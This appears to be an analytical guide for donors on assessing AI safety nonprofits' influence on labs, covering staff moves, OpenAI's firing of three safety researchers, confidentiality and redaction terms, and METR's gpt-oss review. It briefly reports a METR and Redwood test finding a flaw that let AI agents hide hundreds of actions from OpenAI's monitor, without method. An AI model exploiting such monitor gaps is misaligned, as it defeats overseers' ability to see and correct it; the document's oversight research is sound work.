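Some organisations may be unable to disclose everything. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the kinds of information that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality. An organisation that can't name a client or show a contract can usually still give the total it receives from labs, the share from the largest one, and the value of its free computing.

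## Reading staff moves

Researchers move both ways between labs and safety nonprofits, and a nonprofit can present either move to donors as a success. A researcher who leaves for a lab brings the nonprofit's methods and still knows whom to call at the nonprofit. When a nonprofit hires from a lab, it gains someone who knows what data the lab keeps and what its engineers can use.

### Who has moved

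Many people change jobs without announcing it, but lists of authors and staff can help show when they moved. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that labs should preserve people's ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. It also lists the employers of about 40 researchers as of July 2025. Two of them had moved to METR by November 2026, according to its staff list.

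| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR, by November 2025 |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic in July 2025 | METR, by November 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI until April 2024 | Apollo's board, by January 2026 |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo in July 2025 | OpenAI, until October 2026 |
| Fabien Roger | Redwood in December 2023 | Anthropic, by July 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, 2019 to October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
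| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, then the Carnegie Endowment from 2024 | Anthropic |

METR hired Cunningham, a former OpenAI data scientist, for the team that studies, among other things, how well benchmark scores predict what AI can do in real work. Benton's knowledge of Anthropic could be useful now that METR is examining the company from the inside, but it could also make METR look less independent. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. A donor reading its findings about Anthropic should check whether former Anthropic staff took part and whether they still own shares in it.

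The second researcher on both lists is Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist before METR hired him. His move didn't add a researcher to the field, so a funder of both organisations shouldn't count it as growth.

Some people join a lab and later leave for another organisation. According to GovAI's page *Jade Leung*, Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), became governance lead at OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. She probably carried ideas both into and out of OpenAI, which makes it hard to say how much of her influence should be credited to GovAI.

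Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and contributed much of ARC Evals' 2023 proposal for RSPs. Anthropic named him among the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. That gave him a formal position at Anthropic around the time it adopted its RSP, and a donor tracing that policy would want to know whether he used the position to influence it. He later worked in government, and more recently the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee.

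### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo. In July 2025, Korbak and Wang were both at the British government's AI Security Institute. Korbak had also worked on honesty training at Anthropic, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, and earlier at the nonprofit FAR.AI, according to its profile of him. Balesni was thus the only one of the three to have worked at a safety nonprofit recently.

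*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, is the fullest account. It shows how one well-placed person can bring an outsider's idea to a company's leaders. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid models that reason for longer without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Few nonprofits could get a proposal to those people that quickly by writing to the company.

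Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, raised concerns inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Before the investigation, Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had worked with Korbak and Balesni on the 2025 paper.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed a model's design because of either proposal. After the dismissals, its research leaders agreed that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

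On 1 September, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI started looking for a leak, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

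The two sides disagree about why:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him verbally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He replied that "talking to METR was my job."
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and says he removed company secrets before sharing it.
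- **Wang** says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her, she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem.
- **OpenAI**, in a statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says it found a breach of trust beyond what they have described.

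All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But either account shows a donor the risks of relying on personal channels. If OpenAI is right, informal contact with outsiders led its staff to break its rules. Korbak's account would mean that an employee could lose his job for contact the job required. Either way, outside evaluators lost two of their best contacts at OpenAI in one afternoon.

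The damage may go beyond those two. In an X post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. Wang fears that employees won't tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both accounts come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, but the fear would be understandable. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

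OpenAI's formal relationships survived better. Korbak worried that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but about six weeks later it announced the embedded assessments. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether METR would have got the broader assessment it proposed if Korbak had still been there to argue for it.

The three researchers also asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has done some of this by telling staff to share information with METR's embedded researchers, except in certain categories such as model architectures. A written rule like this is more useful to a nonprofit than a friendly contact because it still applies after the contact leaves.

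*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measures how much such contacts can be worth in American lobbying. When a senator left office, the revenue generated by lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting. The lobbyists still knew as much about politics, so their clients had evidently been paying in part for the connection. A nonprofit that depends on one sympathetic employee at a lab should likewise expect to lose some of its influence when that employee leaves.

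### Placement, lost talent and capture

One can read a nonprofit researcher's move to a lab as an achievement of the nonprofit, a loss to it, or a reason to distrust what its staff say about labs. Carlsmith discusses all three in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explains his own move. He went to help design the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He thought his background especially suited him to the work, but he wasn't sure he had made the right decision.

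He accepts that Anthropic may already be absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the problem. His old team at Open Philanthropy had tried to produce public write-ups on AI questions, similar to GiveWell's, so that outsiders could check the funder's reasoning. Small donors have few other sources of this kind, and they also lose out if the team's work suffers. Departures also hurt evaluators, because these organisations are small. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC, and labs can offer shares that no charity can match.

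A person may also have less influence inside a lab than their job title suggests. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left OpenAI by May 2024. One was Jan Leike. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team he co-led, but he complained that the team was struggling to get any.

The third worry is capture, in which people go easy on a company because they hope to work for it. Researchers have studied this among regulators, with mixed results. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. If the lawyers who later joined private law firms had been currying favour with future employers, their enforcement should have been weaker. Overall, the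 evidence fitted the opposite explanation, that lawyers enforced the rules aggressively to show their skill, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting.

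One plausible explanation for the difference is that law firms want to hire lawyers who win hard cases, whereas a patent examiner does little to impress a company by rejecting its application. AI evaluators probably face both incentives. A lab is likely to want a researcher who finds a flaw its own staff missed, so hopes of a job there may not soften technical findings much. It is less likely to want someone who has argued in public that it shouldn't be allowed to release its model. A donor therefore has more reason to worry about capture when an organisation gives opinions on policy than when it reports measurements, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluators.

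Joining a lab doesn't always make people quiet. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval to publish about his work there, but could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. A less prominent recruit might not get such terms, and Carlsmith acknowledges that social pressure, a busy job and shares in the company could still affect what he says.

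### Testing a claimed placement

A nonprofit that counts a former employee's job at a lab as an achievement should be able to answer three questions. What did the person change there? Who would otherwise have held the post? What did the nonprofit lose? Together the answers give the net effect of the move:

(what the person achieves at the lab − what the next candidate would have achieved) − (what the person would have achieved at the nonprofit − what their replacement achieves)

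Suppose a researcher moves from a nonprofit to a lab and does 10 units of good a year there, where the next candidate would have done 7. At the nonprofit, the researcher would have done 5 units, and their replacement does 3. The net effect of the move is (10 − 7) − (5 − 3) = 1 unit a year, a tenth of what the nonprofit might claim. If the next candidate would have done 9 units, the net effect is −1, so the move did harm even though the researcher did well at the lab.

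The runner-up for a safety post may well share the views of the person hired. Wang says she and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development, and guesses that they made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If she is roughly right, a lab can find many people who share a nonprofit's concerns without hiring from the nonprofit. A placement probably makes more difference if the person has a rare skill or the authority to make decisions.

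Balesni's case looks weaker under this test than the story of the Slack channel suggests. He took a proposal about monitorability to Pachocki, but Pachocki was an author of the 2025 paper and already knew the argument. Several other OpenAI staff had signed the paper too. Balesni probably got the proposal discussed sooner and more widely than it would have been, but Apollo could hardly claim to have introduced the idea to OpenAI through him. Apollo lost a founding member in exchange. The loss can't have crippled Apollo, since a year later it could promise OpenAI a team of six for four months.

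Karnofsky clearly had an effect at Anthropic. He had funded AI safety work and helped develop the idea of RSPs before he led the company's revision that removed the promise to pause, as Williams and Freund note. This counts in favour of his placement only if the revision was an improvement. Anthropic's main reasons for it, such as competition and slow governments, would have existed without him, and someone else might have led a similar revision. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he could probably have joined the company without his work at Open Philanthropy.

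When a nonprofit hires someone from a lab, a donor can ask what the nonprofit has since produced that it couldn't have produced before. In Cunningham's case, this might be a study whose design depended on knowing what data labs collect. METR would also need to explain why it couldn't have learned this by asking someone still at a lab.

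## Allowing for what confidentiality hides

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research finished a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, according to a Reuters story carried by the broadcaster CNA. A donor who judged METR's influence on OpenAI in September would probably have known nothing about the test or its findings.

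Agreements between labs and evaluators can hide six things from a donor:

1. that the evaluator has access to an unreleased model or an internal system
2. which lab provided the access
3. what the evaluator found
4. what it advised the lab to do
5. whether the lab followed the advice
6. that someone removed information from the published account

The fifth matters most for a claim of influence, and the evaluator may not know the answer either. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. Even if both were free to tell a donor everything they knew, the donor would still be relying on OpenAI's word.

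A donor may also be unable to find out which of the six an agreement covers. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, and one excerpt lists the contract's own terms as confidential information.

### METR's rules for its staff

METR's confidentiality policy, as it stood on 17 February 2026, shows how thoroughly an evaluator can keep a lab's secrets. It has six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The most restricted levels cover unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and which lab made them. Only the researchers on an evaluation may see the model's outputs. They refer to the model by a random codename such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

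METR also warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, and new employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. If an employee said no about one lab but declined to answer about another, the listener could guess that METR was working with the second. A donor who asks METR about a current evaluation and gets no answer should therefore draw no conclusion from that.

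Asking someone else at METR may not help. After a METR researcher tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some METR staff could read even a redacted version (METR, 2026), so most of the researcher's colleagues couldn't have vouched for what the exercise achieved.

METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on labs, so donors can't tell from their remarks which labs have listened to them in private. METR's confidentiality policy also lists forecasting on public prediction markets, on topics where METR may have inside knowledge, as an easy mistake to make. Donors who rely on forecasts of what a nonprofit will achieve at a lab will therefore tend to lack input from the people who know most.

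None of this should count against METR. Labs would be unlikely to share unreleased models with an organisation that talked about them, and the policy equally protects METR's critics and supporters from rumours. But it leaves donors to learn about METR's influence from what the agreements allow METR to publish.

### What the agreements allow evaluators to publish

The table compares five sets of terms.

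| Work | What the public could get | What the lab controlled | Would readers learn of a redaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-4, 2023 | Whatever OpenAI chose to publish | Any disclosure of METR's findings | METR had no right to tell them |
| OpenAI's contracts, excerpts from November 2025 | The evaluator's report, after OpenAI's review | Written approval before publication | The excerpts don't promise it |
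| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR's own report on four companies | Each company's non-public information, and the option of a silent exit | Only if METR thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | A broad summary | Redaction of sensitive information | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Two reports | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |

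METR's non-disclosure agreements for its early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave it neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. OpenAI chose to describe the GPT-4 tests in the model's system card.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR negotiated much more freedom. The four companies couldn't veto the report. As a courtesy, METR showed them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and until it had approved any, it could leave without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and left this way, the published list of participants would be the same.

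METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected the report. It offered the silent exit partly to protect those relationships, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But if the report doesn't criticise Meta, for example, a donor can't conclude that METR had no criticisms.

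METR began the report by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted in the text. It made almost the same statement about OpenAI at the top of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces. For the monitoring exercise under way that summer, METR and Redwood agreed to stricter terms. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had.

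Keeping most of the 61 pages private made sense, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help anyone trying to do so. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood also said the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. Neither point explains why readers couldn't be told that a redaction existed, since a sentence saying that OpenAI had removed two findings would hardly help an attacker. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

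Apollo's November agreement addresses this problem. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the pilot. Each of the pilot's two reports will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects that conclusion.

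A separate rule covers what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that Apollo had been relying on something OpenAI wouldn't confirm, but not necessarily what it was.

The promise not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable may be hard to enforce, because unfavourable findings about a model will often involve information that OpenAI could plausibly call a trade secret or a security risk. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that limits on the published evidence could make it difficult for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think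 the structure of the November assessments makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants to.

They are probably right that OpenAI could hide a particular fact. But OpenAI would find it harder to hide that it was withholding something important, as long as Apollo uses its right to say so. Other evaluators may not have the same protection. Transluce, for example, can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for being able to dictate different terms to each assessor. Because the terms can differ, a donor can't infer from Apollo's terms what Transluce or METR had to leave out.

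### Uncredited influence and flattering results

Secrecy leads donors into two errors. They give an evaluator no credit for changes they never hear about, and they take the published results as typical when labs have helped to select them.

As an example of the second error, suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments, and three are unfavourable to the lab. The lab makes a silent exit from two of those three, so the public sees eight assessments, of which one is unfavourable. The rate of unfavourable results appears to be 12.5% when it is really 30%.

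More generally,

published odds = true odds × (share of unfavourable results published / share of favourable results published).

In the example, the true odds of an unfavourable result are 3/7. Evaluators publish a third of the unfavourable results and all the favourable ones, so the published odds are 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. The bias arises because unfavourable results are published less often than favourable ones. If labs left half of all assessments unpublished for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a shortage of staff, about 30% of the published results would still be unfavourable.

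When unfavourable results stay confidential, labs look safer than they are, but the effect on claims of influence is less obvious. An unfavourable result gives the lab something to fix, so the hidden assessments are also the ones where the evaluator had the best chance to change something. Suppose that, of the two labs that left, one repaired the fault and the other ignored the warning. The public record would then omit one of the evaluator's successes and one of its failures.

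These omissions don't necessarily cancel out. A lab has good reason to publicise advice it has acted on. OpenAI, for instance, said in response to the summary of the monitoring exercise that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards". A lab has much less reason to approve a paragraph about advice it rejected. Published accounts therefore probably overstate the share of evaluators' advice that labs follow, even though they understate the number of changes evaluators have brought about.

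The terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts could hide the most valuable kind of influence. Under one excerpt, anything an evaluator discovers by using a non-public model is OpenAI's confidential information. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the date the evaluator wants to publish. If an evaluator persuaded OpenAI to cancel a release, the evaluator would therefore need OpenAI's approval to publish its findings about that model. The same applies to findings about a dangerous early version that OpenAI fixes before launch.

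Under terms like these, a donor would expect to see no public evidence that METR or Apollo had stopped a release if neither ever had, but also if one of them had done so once or twice. The lack of evidence should somewhat lower a donor's confidence that either has stopped one, because a cancelled release is hard to keep from employees and journalists, but much less than it would if evaluators could speak freely.

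### How much to count a claim that nobody can check

A nonprofit might tell donors that it persuaded a frontier lab to delay a model, but that it can't name the lab. If donors gave this claim full credit, any organisation with a non-disclosure agreement could improve its standing by making vague claims that nobody could refute. Giving it no credit would also be a mistake, because donors would then favour evaluators whose work at labs was harmless enough to publish, and an evaluator would have a reason to turn down sensitive work that might do more good.

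The likelihood ratio gives a value in between. Suppose the donor is initially 30% confident that the nonprofit caused such a delay. The donor thinks the nonprofit would claim this 60% of the time if it had caused one and 30% of the time if it hadn't. A false claim needn't be dishonest, because the nonprofit might have sent a warning, seen a delay and assumed a connection. The ratio is 2, which raises the donor's confidence to 46%. If the delay would have been worth 10 units, the claim raises the nonprofit's expected credit by only 1.6, from 3 to 4.6.

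The 30% figure for a mistaken claim should depend mainly on the nonprofit's record. Some private work later becomes public, and a donor can then compare what the nonprofit said at the time with what happened. METR first described its test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and published more detailed findings in May, so a donor can check whether the first account was exaggerated. If a nonprofit's earlier claims have mostly proved accurate, the donor might lower the figure to 10%, and the same claim would then raise the donor's confidence to 72%.

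A detailed claim of influence should also count for more than a vague one. A nonprofit that says it caused a lab to postpone a release by at least a month in the first half of 2026 risks being proved wrong by information that emerges later. "We have influenced several labs" carries no such risk, because it will be true of almost any evaluator on some reading.

A donor also has to decide how much to hold silence against a nonprofit, which depends on the contract. Suppose a strict agreement means an organisation with influence would say nothing 90% of the time, and one without influence 95% of the time. Silence then lowers the donor's confidence that the nonprofit has influence only from 30% to 29%. If the organisation is free to speak, the figures might be 40% and 90%, and silence lowers it from 30% to 16%. A donor who doesn't know the terms can't tell which estimate to use.

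### Making the terms public

The easiest remedy for confidentiality is for evaluators to disclose the terms they work under. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed several possible arrangements in a questionnaire for AI companies. An evaluator might be free to publish without the company's approval once the model was out, or only after the company had reviewed and perhaps redacted the text. The company might also promise in advance to print an independently written report in the model card without redactions. A donor can ask the evaluator which terms apply, and the answer shouldn't reveal anything about a lab's technology.

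An evaluator may have to reply that its contract forbids it to answer. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores how open AI developers are, has a sensible way to treat such replies. One indicator covers how much a developer pays for licensed data. The developer gets the point if it describes the payments or says its contracts prohibit disclosure. OpenAI provided no information and scored zero. A donor could likewise give a nonprofit credit for openness if it identifies the restriction, though the restriction is not evidence that the nonprofit influenced the lab.

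Redaction statements are also easy to provide, and the monitoring exercise shows why evaluators should insist on them. But the ones METR has used are too narrow. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies also removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mention these individually. Whether a company took METR's advice in April might have no bearing on how risky its agents were in March. METR could therefore truthfully state that nobody had redacted anything highly relevant to its conclusions, even if a company had removed every reference to how it responded to the advice. A donor would need a second statement, about redactions that concern advice and the lab's response to it.

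### Telling funders in confidence

Large funders can ask for a private briefing. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible but distinguishes three audiences. Developers may need every detail of a vulnerability. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive some sensitive information under controls. The public should get enough to understand the results without learning how to misuse a model.

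The post doesn't list donors among the trusted bodies, but a donor needs much less information than a regulator does. A donor can judge influence by knowing what the evaluator advised, when it gave that advice, and what the lab did next, without seeing the prompts that broke a safeguard.

The lab's consent is the main obstacle. OpenAI's excerpts include exceptions for court orders and information already public, among other things, but not for funders. If a nonprofit needs the lab's permission for each briefing, the lab will probably agree more readily when the story reflects well on it, and the funder will get the same favourable selection as the public.

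A funder can reduce this bias by choosing the cases itself. Suppose a nonprofit lists ten private claims of influence, identified only by number, the funder picks three at random, and the labs agree in advance to confirm or deny whichever it picks. If the labs confirm two of the three, a standard correction for small samples adds one to the number confirmed and two to the number checked, which gives 3/5. The funder could then give each of the other seven claims about a 60% chance of being true, which is a rough estimate but is based on more than the nonprofit's reputation.

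Small donors would still have to trust the funder. The funder could help them by publishing how many claims it checked and how many held up, without naming any labs. It should also disclose any investments in the labs concerned.

### Publishing later, and publishing the lab's response

A donor can still learn from a two-year-old case whether a nonprofit tends to change what labs do, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to use needs the findings at once. One of OpenAI's excerpts lifts confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. By then the nonprofit may have raised money several times on claims that nobody could check. It could write down each claim in full at the time and leave the dated record with a lawyer, so that it couldn't adjust the story to fit what the lab later did.

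When a lab only needs time to repair a fault, the delay can be much shorter. METR published more about Anthropic's monitoring within about two months of its first account, and the summary of the exercise at OpenAI came out ten weeks after the work ended.

A lab can also disclose what it did with advice. After outside assessors reviewed its safety experiments for gpt-oss, OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is the fifth item on the list of things that agreements can hide, and OpenAI disclosed it without exposing anything that obviously needed protection. Disclosure may have been easier than usual because OpenAI was about to release the model's weights anyway. But a lab could publish the same kind of list for a closed model and describe the sensitive recommendations only in general terms.

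Silent exits need a different remedy, since there may be no report in which to disclose anything. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments, includes an entry for Claude Opus 4.6 stating that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of the model. Readers can see from the entry that a result is missing, though it doesn't show that the model did badly. In the ten-assessment example, a donor who knew that ten had started and eight had finished could work out that between one and three were unfavourable.

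METR could publish such a count for its next industry-wide assessment. But there are so few frontier labs that people would quickly guess which had left, and a lab that feared this might refuse to join. A combined annual figure from several evaluators would protect labs better. It would also be less useful to a funder considering one evaluator, who would know how many assessments had disappeared across the field but not which evaluators they came from.

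## Checking claims against documents and people at the lab

METR (2025) describes how OpenAI responded to METR's advice on the open-weight model gpt-oss. The account originally mentioned differences between an early draft of an OpenAI paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential, and METR did so and told its readers. The passage would have been useful to a donor, because a draft shows what a lab was planning before it got the advice.

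Donors seldom see drafts, but they can compare the versions a lab has published and sometimes talk to people who wrote or read the drafts. Donors should start with the documents, because an interviewer who knows the dates will ask better questions and notice when someone misremembers.

### Tracing a change through the documents

1. Collect every version of the lab's text. Labs replace old policies, but the web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a dated log of changes. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, also keeps entries for superseded documents. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* sits beside an entry for version 1.0, which the archive marks as defunct.
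2. Mark what changed, including deletions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind removed autonomy from its list of dangers. A footnote explains that a new section on misalignment covers most of that risk. Someone who only searched the new version for "autonomy" might wrongly conclude that the lab had stopped worrying about it.
3. Date the change. The publication date is the latest point at which the lab can have made up its mind. Later advice can't have caused the change, and advice from the week before probably came too late to cause a large one.
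4. Search for the proposal's first appearance. To support METR's claim to have introduced frontier safety policies, for example, a donor would need something older than Anthropic's first policy, such as a dated proposal sent to a lab.
5. Compare the wording, including exact numbers and shared mistakes, and search for the same phrases in other organisations' documents.
6. Read the acknowledgements and footnotes. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the credit to ARC Evals for help with the self-replication tests tells a donor which pages to compare with ARC Evals' own work.
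7. Look for earlier sources inside the lab and rival sources outside it. These include papers by the lab's own researchers, requests from governments, and proposals by other nonprofits.

The last step takes the longest, and a nonprofit has little reason to do it for the donor.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Evaluators who use process tracing test a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. They often sort this evidence into four kinds, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named in the 1990s. The kinds differ in how much finding the evidence strengthens a claim and how much failing to find it weakens the claim. The table shows this with invented probabilities for a donor who starts 30% confident in a claim of influence.

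| Test | Chance of finding the evidence with influence | Chance without | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 45% | 36% | 24% |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 41% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 3% | 93% | 2% |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence for or against a claim changes the donor's confidence only slightly. For example, Google DeepMind links to METR's page on RSPs in its February 2025 framework but cites four other sources in the same footnote.

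A claim that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing the test doesn't prove much. If ARC Evals shaped Anthropic's first RSP, its staff must have advised Anthropic before the policy was published on 19 September 2023. If they had first spoken in October, the claim would be false. Anthropic thanks them in the policy, so the claim passes. But Anthropic could have settled the policy's main points before ARC Evals gave any advice.

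A smoking gun nearly proves a claim, but not finding one weakens the claim only slightly. One example would be an email in which one of Anthropic's drafters agrees to add the promise to pause because ARC Evals suggested it. Most decisions leave no such email, and outsiders would rarely see one if it existed.

Doubly decisive evidence can either confirm or refute a claim. For the claim that Anthropic's promise to pause came from ARC Evals, it might be a complete set of dated drafts with the drafters' comments. The claim is almost certainly true if the promise appears only after ARC Evals proposed it and the drafters give that as their reason, and almost certainly false if the promise is in a draft that predates any contact with ARC Evals.

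The same document can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Anthropic's thanks to ARC Evals almost prove that ARC Evals gave advice. They are only a hoop test for the claim that the advice brought about the promise to pause, so passing it keeps that claim plausible without confirming it.

### A strong case: METR and the gpt-oss tests

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking, and checked whether it reached the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method.

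The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results for an older model, o4-mini. They could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out the model's abilities, but only ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | What remains unclear |
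|---|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Fixed problems that had made scores too high, and retested all the models | Who found the problems |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which another model, o3, had inserted errors | Whether OpenAI was already going to do this |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots | Which plots were already in the draft |
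| State what a low-resource attacker is assumed to have | Described a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing | Why such an attacker counts as low-resource |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained not to refuse | How much of this the draft already contained |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but kept its thresholds private | What the thresholds are, and how OpenAI set them |

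METR counts the first five as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. By its count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations overall. These were five of the seven on bringing out the model's abilities, two of the six on additional tests, and one of the three requests for other information. OpenAI did not implement the one suggested safeguard. It implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11.

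METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations. The review summary in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives only combined totals for all reviewers: OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. METR may have counted its nine from OpenAI's list of changes. If so, the ninth is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as only partly addressed.

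The joint totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves five for the other reviewers, but subtracting its six urgent recommendations from the 12 urgent ones leaves six. Perhaps another reviewer marked as urgent a recommendation that METR had also made but hadn't considered urgent. A donor would need the full list to be sure.

The public also can't see much of what OpenAI declined. OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, which OpenAI refused because no other test gave the same signal. None of the three seems to be among METR's six urgent recommendations, since METR reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all of those. OpenAI told METR why it declined the others, but neither organisation's account lists METR's remaining eight recommendations, so a donor can't judge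 whether the most demanding advice was among them.

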